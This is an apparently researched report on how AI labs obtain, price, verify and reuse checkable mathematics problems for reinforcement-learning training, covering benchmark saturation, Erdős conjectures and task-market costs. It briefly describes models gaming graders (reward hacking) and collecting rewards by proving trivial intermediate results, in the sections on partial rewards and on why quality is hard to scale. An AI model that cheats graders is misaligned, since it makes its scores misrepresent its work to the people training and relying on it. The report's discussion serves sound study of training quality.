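| 10,000 | 5% | 34% | 84% |
| 6,000 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| **Useful problems** | **50,000** | **16,000** | **10,000** |

The first improvement makes 40,000 problems too easy and brings only 6,000 into range. To get back to 50,000 useful problems, people would have to write 34,000 new ones that the improved model fails at least some of the time. A third improvement would leave 4,000 useful problems and a fourth would leave none.

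The useful stock falls because this invented pool has fewer problems at each harder level, so the useful range covers fewer problems as it moves up. If the pool had more hard problems than easy ones, the first improvement would increase the useful stock. Real collections look more like the invented pool. Chinese school exams made up over half of the human-written problems collected for Big-Math, and more than four-fifths of the 78,000 open problems that Lu, Kumar and colleagues gave to gpt-oss-120b were too easy for it.

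The 70% cut-off makes the loss look more abrupt than it is. At a pass rate of 91%, a group of eight attempts still includes a failure about half the time, so the model would keep learning something from the 25,000 problems in the second group until the second improvement.

### From release to saturation

Mathematics tests give a rough idea of how quickly models improve. In 2021 OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of problems that a bright middle-school pupil could solve in two to eight steps. Skuse reports in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* that GPT-4 solved 92% of them about two years later. MATH, a set of 12,500 school competition problems, also appeared in 2021. The best models then solved about 5% of it, and a typical computer science PhD student solved about 40%. OpenAI's o1 reached 94.8% in 2024.

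The AIME sets new problems every year, so models cannot have memorised the latest paper. OpenAI reported in September 2024 that GPT-4o solved about 12% of the 2024 problems and o1 about 74%. In August 2025, GPT-5 solved about 95% of the 2025 problems. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems, but only after people had translated them into formal language, and three of the solutions took a total of three days. Skuse notes that a year later, experimental systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of that year's six problems in ordinary language and within the contest's time limits.

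Humanity's Last Exam has remained difficult for longer. It appeared in January 2025 with about 2,500 specialist questions from many subjects, and the best models at first scored under 10%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports scores of 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra, both with tools. Astra scores higher than Fable on research mathematics, so the remaining questions probably depend more on specialist knowledge than on mathematical reasoning.

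| Problem set | Released | Level | Leading score | Time to about 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2021 | Middle school | 92% (GPT-4, 2023) | About 2 years |
| MATH | 2021 | School competitions | 94.8% (o1, 2024) | About 3 years |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | November 2024 | Olympiad to early research | 50% (GPT-5.4 Pro, spring 2026) | Not reached by then |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Specialist, many subjects | 65.0% (Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026) | Not reached |
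| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | Research | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | About 1 year |

Tier 4 is far harder than GSM8K but lasted about half as long. Writing harder problems has therefore not made benchmarks last longer so far.

### FrontierMath from under 2% to 98%

The research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024 because models were close to perfect scores on the older tests. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the original 300 problems, and no model solved even 2% of them. The Fields medallist Terence Tao expected that models would not solve the hardest for several years. In *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, the QbitAI reporter henry (2026) recalls a line from Epoch's website suggesting that AI might not solve some of the later Tier 4 problems for decades.

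The score of under 2% was on the test's original problems, now called Tiers 1–3, while the recent scores near 100% are on Tier 4, a smaller and harder set that Epoch added in July 2025. On Tiers 1–3, OpenAI's o3 reached 25.2% in December 2024 and GPT-5.2 Thinking later reached 40.7%, according to *GPT-5.4 cracked a 20-year math problem* from Garry's List. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 50% in spring 2026. A model that solves nearly all of Tier 4 would presumably do very well on the easier tiers too.

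Scores on Tier 4 rose gradually at first. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported 13% for GPT-5 Pro in autumn 2025, and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%. In mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 83.0% and Claude Fable 5 reached 87.8%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, equivalent to 40 of 41 problems.

Better answer keys explain part of that jump. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems in June 2026 and removed another 7, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 of 48 problems on the uncorrected version. If all 18 were among the problems that were neither corrected nor removed, it had already solved about 60% of those. The real improvement from spring to September could then have been from about 60% to 98%, which is still very fast.

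Leaked answers are a less likely explanation. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The difference is not statistically significant, but a leak would have raised the score on the problems OpenAI could see.

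Some solutions took shortcuts. GPT-5.4 Pro apparently solved one problem by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, but that GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to Pantone's own.

A model's first success on a problem is often a sign that the problem will soon be too easy. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* argues that if a model finds the right ideas even once in many attempts, a later model is more likely to find them reliably. By October 2025, models had solved 57% of FrontierMath at least once, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. In Tier 4 alone, the number solved at least once rose from 13 of 48 to 17 with GPT-5.2 Pro, and stood at 20 after Epoch had tested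 GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro. By September 2026, models had solved every problem in the corrected set. A lab could track which of its training problems have been solved at least once to predict which will stop being useful next.

### Which models have outgrown a problem

A problem that is too easy for one model can still be too hard for another. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research problems whose solutions are not public, gave ten new problems to five systems in October. The best system, ProofCouncil, a program that organises many calls to GPT-6 Astra, solved nine for $1,888. Astra on its own solved seven for $36. Both had solved two fewer in the previous round. A system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none, at a cost of about $2,000.

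A company training an open-weight model could therefore still use many problems that are now too easy for OpenAI's models. The shortage affects the leading labs first, and they also have the most money to spend on new problems.

Thirty experts met for two days to judge the proofs for these ten problems, because a program could not. That is too much expert work for grading in training. Skuse observes that it is becoming harder to think of difficult questions with clean, simple answers. If mathematicians have to switch from short answers to written proofs to stay ahead of the models, their new problems may be hard enough but no longer easy to check.

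### Unsolved problems as a supply

An unsolved conjecture has no answer key, but if someone states it in Lean, the proof checker can verify any proof that a model submits. This makes it possible to test models on problems that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades. FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch's test of 68 open conjectures, works this way. A model can succeed by either proving or disproving a conjecture, so the problem is fair even if the conjecture is false.

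Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, has collected 1,217 of them on a website. In August 2026, when 652 of these were open, Bloom chose a set of 68. Bloom looked for the most difficult and interesting problems, ones that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. A Google DeepMind project had already written 50 of the 68 in Lean. AI translated the other 18, and Bloom checked the translations.

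The oldest of these questions dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The sets {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} are examples. Dividing the largest number in a set of n numbers by 2ⁿ gives 8/16 for the first set and 7/16 for the second. Erdős asked whether this fraction always stays above some fixed positive number, however large the set is. Mathematicians had got it down to about 0.22, and GPT-6 Astra proved that it can be as small as one likes.

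That result did not count towards Astra's official score because it cost $405, and each attempt was limited to $300 and 72 hours. Five models each tried every conjecture once under these limits. Astra solved two, or 3%, and the others solved none. Running one model on the full set costs roughly $20,000, so Epoch AI estimates a cost of about $10,000 per solution. With further attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved five conjectures in all, at a total cost of over $220,000.

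Epoch AI credits many of the 17 solutions found by 29 October to OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs earlier that month. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, the mathematician Frank Calegari (2026) calls the release a watershed but says the papers are badly written and some are wrong. The risk of errors matters less for results with a Lean proof. OpenAI has not disclosed how many problems it tried or what it spent, so outsiders cannot tell how often its model solves such conjectures.

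Proofs can also be far longer in Lean than in ordinary language. OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026 took 18 pages in ordinary language. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). A model with a correct argument can therefore run out of budget before it produces a proof that Lean accepts, and a training system would mark that attempt as a failure.

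FrontierMath: Open Problems, a separate Epoch collection, uses custom programs instead of Lean to check answers. Each answer must be a concrete object, such as a graph or an algorithm, and the program checks whether it has the required properties. The program cannot confirm that no such object exists, and Epoch AI guesses in *About FrontierMath* that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution. In training, a problem without a solution would look exactly like a very hard one. By July 2026 OpenAI had bought access to the checking programs, which a lab could use for training as well as testing.

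Few unsolved problems are ready for use. Bloom's website has 652, and only some have Lean statements. Another set has 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, though their mathematical interest is uncertain. Epoch's open problems add 50, and HorizonMath, a similar collection, adds 101. The total is about 1,300 before removing duplicates, less than a tenth of the 17,000 problems in DAPO's training list. Mathematicians have published many more conjectures, but somebody would have to find them, check that they are still open and state them formally.

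It is hard to check that a problem listed as open is still unsolved. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind went through 700 Erdős problems listed as open and solved four. It also found forgotten solutions to nine others, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

### Why a problem that is never solved teaches little

In the training method described earlier, a model learns from the difference between successful and failed attempts at the same problem. Epoch's repeated attempts with GPT-6 Astra show that few unsolved conjectures currently produce both successes and failures.

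| Conjecture | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Problem 74 | 6 of 6 |
| Problem 126 | 4 of 4 |
| Problem 1 (the sums question) | 2 of 4 |
| Problem 548 | 1 of 3 |
| Problem 571 | 1 of 3 |
| 56 other conjectures together | 0 of 172 |

Only three of these 61 conjectures produced both successes and failures. More attempts would probably add others, since most had only two to five and the budgets varied. But the other 56 had 172 failures and no successes, which suggests that their average pass rate is below 2%. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, while four other leading models had failed both in their single attempts. If that is typical, some problems go from too hard to too easy between one model and the next and are hardly ever useful for training.

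A low pass rate is a bigger problem when each attempt is expensive. Suppose a model solves a conjecture once in 100 attempts. Eight attempts have about an 8% chance of including a success, and 64 have a 47% chance. At $300 per attempt, those 64 would cost $19,200. A single training step the size of DAPO's, with 512 problems and 16 attempts at each, would cost about $2.5 million. A lab pays less than these public prices for its own computing, but the attempts would still be very expensive for how much the model learns. Even a success gives the model only one mark for work that may have taken a whole day, and that mark doesn't show which steps mattered.

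Unsolved problems could become more useful if a model is first trained on easier problems until its pass rate on the hard ones is no longer close to zero. Larger budgets also help, since four of the successes in Epoch's attempts cost more than $300.

A lab can also reward partial progress. The sums question suits this well, because a proof for any fraction below 0.22 would have been a new theorem that Lean could check, and the lab could have given a higher reward for a smaller fraction. Most conjectures have no such scale. A lab could reward intermediate results instead, but a person or a model would have to choose them, and a model in training might collect rewards by proving trivial ones. Once somebody has solved a conjecture, a lab can also train on the proof as a worked example.

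### Tao's warning and what it means for training

Tao (2026) thinks mathematics itself could run short of good problems because AI is using up fruitful open ones "in a non-renewable fashion". Anyone can invent an unsolved problem, such as finding the 10^10^10th digit of pi, but almost none of these are fruitful. Tao compares this to a country surrounded by ocean with no drinking water.

On this account, a good problem is valuable for what people learn while working on it. Mathematicians used to find such problems partly by noticing which questions were slightly beyond existing methods. In a later post in the same thread, Tao (2026) argues that AI has flattened these differences in difficulty in many areas, and that companies make matters worse by keeping their failures secret. Even a rumour that someone is working on a question can set off a rush to solve it with AI. Mathematicians may stop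 sharing their most promising ideas in response.

The Erdős problems show signs of this. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of them, told Quanta that there was no longer any point in trying. The number still open fell from 692 earlier in 2026 to 652 by August, before OpenAI's large release.

However, solutions can lead to new questions and methods. Within weeks of OpenAI's unit distance result, Bloom and three colleagues used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture. Calegari points out that the October release barely touched the central problems of the Langlands program, a large project linking number theory to other fields, and that even solving those would not finish number theory. In *Math 2.0*, an October lecture, Tao (2026) agrees that most frontier problems remain unsolved and that there will always be harder ones. The worry is how quickly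 people can find good new questions, which is much harder to measure than how quickly AI answers old ones.

This does not mean that labs will run out of test problems. A test problem only has to be hard, correctly stated and new to the model. Solving it does not have to lead to further results. A few hundred such problems are enough, and people are still producing new ones. First Proof, for instance, plans another round for January 2027. But labs and test builders have to keep paying for replacements, because a good set now lasts only about a year.

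Training needs thousands of problems, but they do not have to interest mathematicians. A tedious calculation that a model gets right three times in ten is a good training problem if the reference answer is correct. The sunflower conjecture, one of the most famous problems on Bloom's list, is a poor one while no model can solve it. If AI solved all 652 open Erdős problems, mathematics would lose much of a collection that Erdős spent his life assembling. The loss to training would be small, because 652 is few compared with the thousands needed and many of these problems are still too hard for models to learn from.

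## What new expert-written problems cost and how many survive checking

A new expert-written problem usually costs a lab between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars. At prices quoted by people in the trade around the start of 2026, $1 billion would pay for between 500,000 and 5 million training tasks. But many of the problems labs buy contain mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, which expert mathematicians had written and reviewed. Checking a problem takes the same expertise as writing one, so a bigger budget increases the supply of problems faster than the supply of correct, hard ones.

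### Prices per problem

Epoch AI reportedly offered mathematicians $300 to $1,000 for each FrontierMath problem, depending on its quality, and offered full-time writers a base of $2,000 a month. The project lead's salary was $200,000 a year, and seven months of it spread over 300 problems adds about $390 to each. A problem therefore cost roughly $700 to $1,400 before review and other overheads.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI can see the solutions to all but 50, and Epoch AI needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with others. Many of the mathematicians who contributed did not know that an AI company was paying, and Epoch AI now says it should have been more open with them.

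Some later offers were higher. AI companies occasionally pay mathematicians around $5,000 per problem, according to The Star's *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test*, a reprinted New York Times article. But money does not attract everyone who could write such problems. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford turned down an invitation to contribute in April 2025 because he wanted a broader, independent and public effort, and he later helped to start First Proof.

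The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe the $500,000 prize pool for Humanity's Last Exam in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The pool offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. That averages $200 for each of the 2,500 public questions, but at least 1,950 of them earned nothing. Everyone with an accepted question also became a co-author of the paper, which appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, but a lab that wants secret training problems cannot offer co-authorship.

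Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write a question that the leading models would get wrong, and about 13,000 succeeded, so each success took more than five attempts on average. The organisers paid nothing for the failed attempts, but a lab that pays writers by the hour would have to pay for those too.

### Prices per task

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees said training tasks in general cost $200 to $2,000 per task. One founder said $20,000 was possible but rare, for especially complex software engineering tasks. One researcher had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000, while a founder said seven figures a quarter was common. At $200 to $2,000 each, a $400,000 contract would buy between 200 and 2,000 tasks.

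The environment for a task can cost extra. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and interviewees put a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. One copy can support hundreds of tasks. If it is used for 200, the website copy adds $100 to the cost of each task and the Slack copy adds $1,500, which may be more than the task itself costs.

Two founders independently said that labs pay four to five times as much for exclusive rights to a task. That ratio makes sense if sellers expect to sell a non-exclusive task to four or five labs. If the $200–$2,000 range refers to non-exclusive tasks, an exclusive one would cost $800 to $10,000. Because several labs can buy the same task, adding up their purchases overstates the number of distinct tasks.

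### Pay per hour

Mercor, Surge AI and similar firms recruit experts and sell their work to labs. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports pay rates that Bloomberg found in October. Several other rates come from job boards. AITraining.jobs gives rates in *The AI Training Rate Card*, which covers early December 2026, and in *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026). AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert* and Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* are listings that give rates for work at Mercor.

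| Work | Advertised pay per hour |
|---|---|
| Attorneys | Up to $400 |
| Law, medicine and finance at Surge AI, US roles | $300 (median) |
| Condensed matter physicists | $170 |
| Software engineers | Up to $120 |
| Mathematics and science at all firms, US roles | $90 (median) |
| Geophysicists at Mercor, designing and reviewing tests | $80–$90 |
| Generalists at Mercor, writing research questions and answers | $50–$60 |
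| All AI training work | $50 (median) |

Firms pay very different rates for similar work. The median rate for US roles in mathematics and science ranged from $37 at Invisible to $114 at AfterQuery. Lawyers earn more than physicists for this work, probably because they can earn more elsewhere, and their questions are not necessarily harder for a model.

Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $930 per person per week, or ten hours' work at $90 an hour, so most of them probably work part-time.

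The wage cost of a task also depends on the time allowed for it. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language article based on interviews with more than 30 workers, describes a retail expert who had to write tasks that a model would fail, such as building a stock-management dashboard. Her time limit fell from eight hours per task to five, and then to three and a half. At an assumed $50 an hour, the wage cost of a task would have fallen from $400 to $175. A lab also pays for management, review and the supplier's profit, so these wage costs are fairly consistent with the price range of $200–$2,000 per task.

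### The computing cost of a task

Mechanize's case for expensive tasks rests on the cost of computing, which Erdil and colleagues worked out in August 2025. Attempts at leading labs' training tasks were then about 100,000 tokens long on average, compared with 20,000 for SWE-bench Verified, an older programming test. Attempts were getting five times longer each year, so Erdil and colleagues expected 500,000 tokens within a year. For the price they used $15 per million tokens, which outside developers paid to use the model Grok 4 through its programming interface (API). With 64 attempts at each task, one training run costs

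500,000 tokens × $15 per million × 64 attempts = $480

and using the task five times costs $2,400. The same calculation with 100,000 tokens gives $480 over five uses. That is why they considered it inefficient, even in 2025, to pay much less than about $500 for a task.

The result depends heavily on the length of an attempt. The table applies the same token price and number of attempts to other lengths, including the million tokens that Epoch AI allows for one FrontierMath problem.

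| Tokens per attempt | One attempt | One run of 64 attempts | Five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 (a fairly short mathematics problem) | $0.24 | $15 | $77 |
| 100,000 (average training task in August 2025) | $1.50 | $96 | $480 |
| 500,000 (forecast for August 2026) | $7.50 | $480 | $2,400 |
| 1,000,000 (limit for a FrontierMath problem) | $15 | $960 | $4,800 |

Mechanize's reasoning therefore gives little support for paying $1,000 for a short mathematics problem, which would cost 13 times as much as the computing spent on it. It gives more support for paying $5,000 for a research-level problem, because a model may think for hundreds of thousands of tokens and five full-length runs cost close to that amount.

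API prices may overstate what a lab pays, because they include a mark-up. If the lab's own cost is a third of the price, the $2,400 falls to $800. Many training tasks are also much shorter than the ones Mechanize has in mind. If an average attempt costs the lab between $0.10 and $1, 320 attempts cost $32 to $320.

Erdil and colleagues defend the API price as an opportunity cost, because a lab could have sold the same computing power to customers. That is true of a lab that turns customers away for lack of chips, but not of one that has idle chips at night or would have to cut its prices to sell more.

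Erdil and colleagues had predicted prices of a few thousand dollars per task. Around the start of 2026, most of the prices Barber and Denain's interviewees gave were lower, but the prediction's deadline was still more than half a year away.

### What $1 billion buys

In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in the following year, as Barber and Denain recount. For 2026, the best guide to spending is what suppliers earn and pay out. Mercor's $4 million a day would come to about $1.5 billion over a year, but that covers many kinds of training data for all its customers, not only checkable problems. *RL Environments and RL for Science* estimated in January that Surge AI was earning close to $1 billion a year.

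The next table shows how many tasks $1 billion buys and what it would cost to train on all of them. It uses Mechanize's figure of $2,400 per task and the lower figure of $800.

| Price per task | Tasks for $1 billion | Computing at $2,400 per task | Computing at $800 per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 5,000,000 | $12 billion | $4 billion |
| $500 | 2,000,000 | $4.8 billion | $1.6 billion |
| $2,000 | 500,000 | $1.2 billion | $0.4 billion |
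| $20,000 | 50,000 | $0.12 billion | $0.04 billion |

Even 500,000 tasks would be about 30 times as many as DAPO's training list contains. Five million would be hard to use, because the $12 billion of computing they would need is more than half of the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026. A lab would buy that many only if each task needed little computing, as short mathematics problems do.

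Working time in general is not scarce either. If half of the $1 billion went on wages at $90 an hour, it would pay for 5.6 million hours. At ten hours a week, Mercor's 30,000 contractors would work almost three times as many in a year, though most of them are not mathematicians or programmers.

A task budget of $1 billion a year is modest compared with spending on computing. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). At that rate, the task budget would equal 5.6% of the annual expense. It would be a larger share of training costs alone, because the expense presumably includes running Claude for customers.

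Computing budgets are also still growing. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic's stock market filing sets out plans for far larger spending. An extra 5% of $567 billion would buy 14 million tasks at $2,000 each, but the company would probably run short of people to check them long before it bought that many.

### How many purchases are sound

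Expert mathematicians reviewed every FrontierMath problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty, and made sure a model could not easily guess the answer. Epoch AI also arranged second reviews of a random sample, which found errors in about 5% of problems. Later estimates of the error rate were 7% to 10%, and an internal audit then flagged about a third of the problems, according to Value the Markets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors*.

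In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. The other 203, or 58%, needed no change. Errors were no more common in the harder Tier 4 problems (38%) than in Tiers 1–3 (43%). The final error rate was about eight times the first estimate, so a lab that gives the problems it buys only a quick second review could badly overestimate their quality.

Humanity's Last Exam had a further source of error. It kept only questions that models appeared to fail, and a model can appear to fail a question because the answer key is wrong. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong answer key, nearly all of those 3,500 would have passed this filter and made up about 27% of the 13,000 questions sent to human review.

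The reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam were not expected to verify every solution in full. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that they spent only a few minutes on each question. Several groups have since audited the exam.

| Audit | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers, before release | Second sample of 200 questions, which students solved in full | Experts disagreed with 15.4% |
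| Review that the organisers cite | Biology, chemistry and health questions | Experts disagreed with about 18% |
| FutureHouse, 2025 | Biology and chemistry questions | About 29% wrong or misleading |
| HLE-Verified, February 2026 | All 2,500 questions | 27% sound as released, 46% repaired, 28% uncertain |

Some of the gap between 18% and 29% comes from how the auditors treated disagreement. The Center for AI Safety and its co-authors found that the 18% would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to count a question as faulty. In some cases another reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter. Reliably checking a specialist question may therefore require several experts and a reply from the author, which can cost more than the question did.

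The most thorough audit is Alibaba's *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Outside experts judged each question, answer and solution, and leading models made eight attempts at each question for comparison. Alibaba's own experts then decided which questions were sound. Two independent teams proposed corrections to each faulty but repairable question, and the in-house experts settled on a final version.

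Their result looks much worse than the others, but the 689 uncertain questions are not necessarily wrong. Many came from fields where experts could not reliably determine the answer, and some of the repaired questions may have had errors only in the written solution. Models' scores provide a rough check on how many questions originally had a wrong statement or answer. After the corrections, scores rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on those questions and by 7 to 10 points overall. If those questions account for the whole gain, they made up about a quarter of the set.

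Zhai and colleagues also found a strong link between models' confidence and errors in the question or answer. A lab could save money by sending an expert only the problems on which strong models confidently disagree with the answer key. But this works less well on the problems a lab most wants to buy, which are the ones models can't solve.

### The price of a sound problem

A lab that pays for every problem, including the faulty ones, can estimate its real cost as

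cost per sound problem = (price + checking) ÷ share that survives

The examples below use invented checking costs and FrontierMath's two survival rates, 58% without repairs and 97% with them.

| Purchase | Price | Checking and repair | Share that survives | Cost per sound problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap task, faulty ones discarded | $200 | $100 | 58% | $520 |
| Typical expert problem, faulty ones discarded | $1,000 | $300 | 58% | $2,240 |
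| Typical expert problem, faulty ones repaired | $1,000 | $600 | 97% | $1,650 |
| Research-level problem, faulty ones repaired | $5,000 | $2,000 | 97% | $7,220 |

Repairing a typical faulty problem is cheaper than replacing it if most faults can be repaired, even though repair doubles the cost of checking. Epoch AI repaired 92% of the faulty FrontierMath problems, but Zhai and colleagues could not settle more than a quarter of the questions they examined.

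Skipping the checks would usually cost more than it saves. If 42% of tasks are faulty and a lab spends $2,400 on computing for each task it buys, it wastes an average of about $1,000 per task, or about $340 at the lower computing cost of $800. This assumes that a faulty task teaches the model nothing. Some faults do less damage, but a task that teaches the model a wrong answer does more.

A problem also has to be the right difficulty for the model. If half of the sound problems are too easy or too hard, the cost per useful problem doubles again, to $3,300 for the typical problem after repair. A large lab can still afford that, though it is more than three times what the problem's author was paid.

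### Why quality is hard to scale

Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most, apart from managing contractors and checking their work, about graders that a model can cheat. A high score has to mean that the model did the task. One founder said that making a grader this reliable takes "many many iterations". For a programming task, this would mean letting a strong model try it, reading the successful attempts to look for cheating, tightening the tests and repeating the process. Even then, tests that catch every wrong program may accept one that is correct but badly designed.

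Hiring more people doesn't speed up task writing much if only a few of them know where models fail. Interviewees said that writing good tasks depends more on knowledge of the subject and skill in prompting models than on a background in machine learning. One lab researcher complained that many sellers instead use AI to put together buggy copies of websites, which are useless for training.

Pressure to keep costs down can also harm quality. Nearly all the Mercor workers interviewed for 凤凰网's article said that as projects went on, requirements grew while time limits and pay shrank. One woman had enjoyed writing questions and marking criteria. On a later, almost identical project, she also had to make the model fail, in the same time and for $8 an hour less.

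Mercor tracks working time with monitoring software. Some workers switch it off and finish their tasks unpaid to avoid seeming slow, so the recorded hours understate how long a good task takes. This could lead managers to set the next time limit too low.

Contractors under this kind of pressure are tempted to use AI, which the data firms strictly forbid. When the retail expert's time limit fell to three and a half hours, she asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her task so they could not answer it. She then asked another chatbot whether the text sounded machine-written and had it make the wording more human. Staff at data firms described filtering out such material as a constant battle.

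Using a chatbot to help word a problem may do no harm. Taking the reference answer from it as well is risky, because buyers want problems on which models are unreliable. A checker who uses the same chatbot could then approve the same mistake.

In mathematics, few people can still write problems that the best models fail. GPT-6 Astra solves nearly all the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, so new problems have to be harder than ones mathematicians drew from their own research. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the first 300 FrontierMath problems, and a lab that wanted 10,000 at that level or above would need far more mathematicians. For its latest test, Epoch AI used open Erdős conjectures instead.

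Everyday work may offer more room for new problems, because models don't always struggle with the same things people do. A model that can pass an advanced physics exam may still give a traveller a route that changes between two railway lines that never meet. Finding such mistakes takes time and imagination but not advanced expertise.

### From mathematics to software and office work

Labs seem to be moving their spending from mathematics towards this kind of work. One founder whom Barber and Denain interviewed expected office tasks to "explode" in 2026. Programming tasks were also becoming more realistic, requiring the model to work across a code editor, a shared repository and a project tracker as an engineer would.

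Programming was the field in most demand in January, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science*. Kourabi and Patel believe demand was so strong that buyers were acquiring failed startups for their private code. Old code is valuable because programmers have already written the fixes and the tests. One automated system produced 21,336 usable tasks from 450,000 proposed changes to public code, a yield of under 5%, without anyone having to write the tasks from scratch.

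Office work has no such archive, so Mercor pays people to create one. Lawyers, consultants or bankers play a team at an invented business, such as a mining company deciding whether to enter the data centre market, and write a hundred or more emails, presentations and forecasts. Mercor calls this world-building. Another team uses the files to set tasks that a model fails, and writes the ideal answers and marking criteria. One group was called "Management Consulting World No. 133", which suggests there are many.

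Such projects are expensive, and often a program alone cannot mark the result, so a model has to grade the work against the written criteria. Much of this spending therefore adds nothing to the stock of strictly checkable problems. If labs do buy less mathematics, the reason may be that office tasks are worth more to their customers, not that mathematicians have run out of problems to sell.

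## How often the same problems can be reused

A lab can probably use each mathematics problem about 25 times in one training run and lose little compared with using fresh problems. A run that would otherwise need half a million problems could then use about 20,000. But the evidence comes from models that are small by current standards. Once a model solves a problem every time, the model learns nothing more from it unless the trainer changes the problem or the training method.

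### Up to 25 uses without a loss

The most direct test is by Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, then tested them on 500 others from the same source. Their measure was test loss, the share of the test problems that a model gets wrong. For the reuse test, they kept the total volume of training fixed and changed how much of it was repetition:

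distinct problems × reuse factor = total volume

At a reuse factor of 1, the model sees every problem once, while at 25 it goes through a set one twenty-fifth as large 25 times. The team drew each smaller set at random with the same mix of difficulties, and ordered the problems from easy to hard in every pass.

Test loss did not get significantly worse up to a reuse factor of 25. At 100, the models clearly overfitted, adapting to the training problems in ways that made them worse at new ones. The limit for this set-up is somewhere between 25 and 100.

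Because the total number of problems, counting repeats, was fixed, a higher reuse factor meant fewer distinct problems, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. If the total was close to one pass through the full collection, the runs with a reuse factor of 100 had only about 500 distinct problems. A larger set might allow more repetition. At 512 problems per step, those runs would have lasted only about 100 steps, so the result is weaker evidence about runs of several thousand steps.

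In the paper's fitted curves, doubling the training data lowers test loss by about 9% for the 72-billion-parameter model and about 3% for the 7-billion-parameter one. If repeated problems are as good as fresh ones when each is used up to 25 times, a lab can double its data between four and five times without finding a new problem. That would cut the largest model's loss by roughly a third.

### The arithmetic of reuse

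A run of 1,000 steps with 512 problems per step needs 512,000 uses. At a reuse factor of 25, 20,480 distinct problems are enough.

| Steps | Uses needed | Distinct problems at 1 use each | At 5 uses | At 25 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 512,000 | 512,000 | 102,400 | 20,480 |
| 10,000 | 5,120,000 | 5,120,000 | 1,024,000 | 204,800 |

If each problem is used 25 times, DAPO's 17,000 problems would last about 830 training steps, and the 168,000 human-written problems that passed Big-Math's filters would last about 8,200.

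These numbers assume that every problem is still worth using, which is far from true for a strong model. Lu, Kumar and colleagues tried 78,000 open problems on gpt-oss-120b, and only about 9,400 (12%) gave any signal. At 25 uses each, those would last about 460 steps, though the set of useful problems would change as the model improved.

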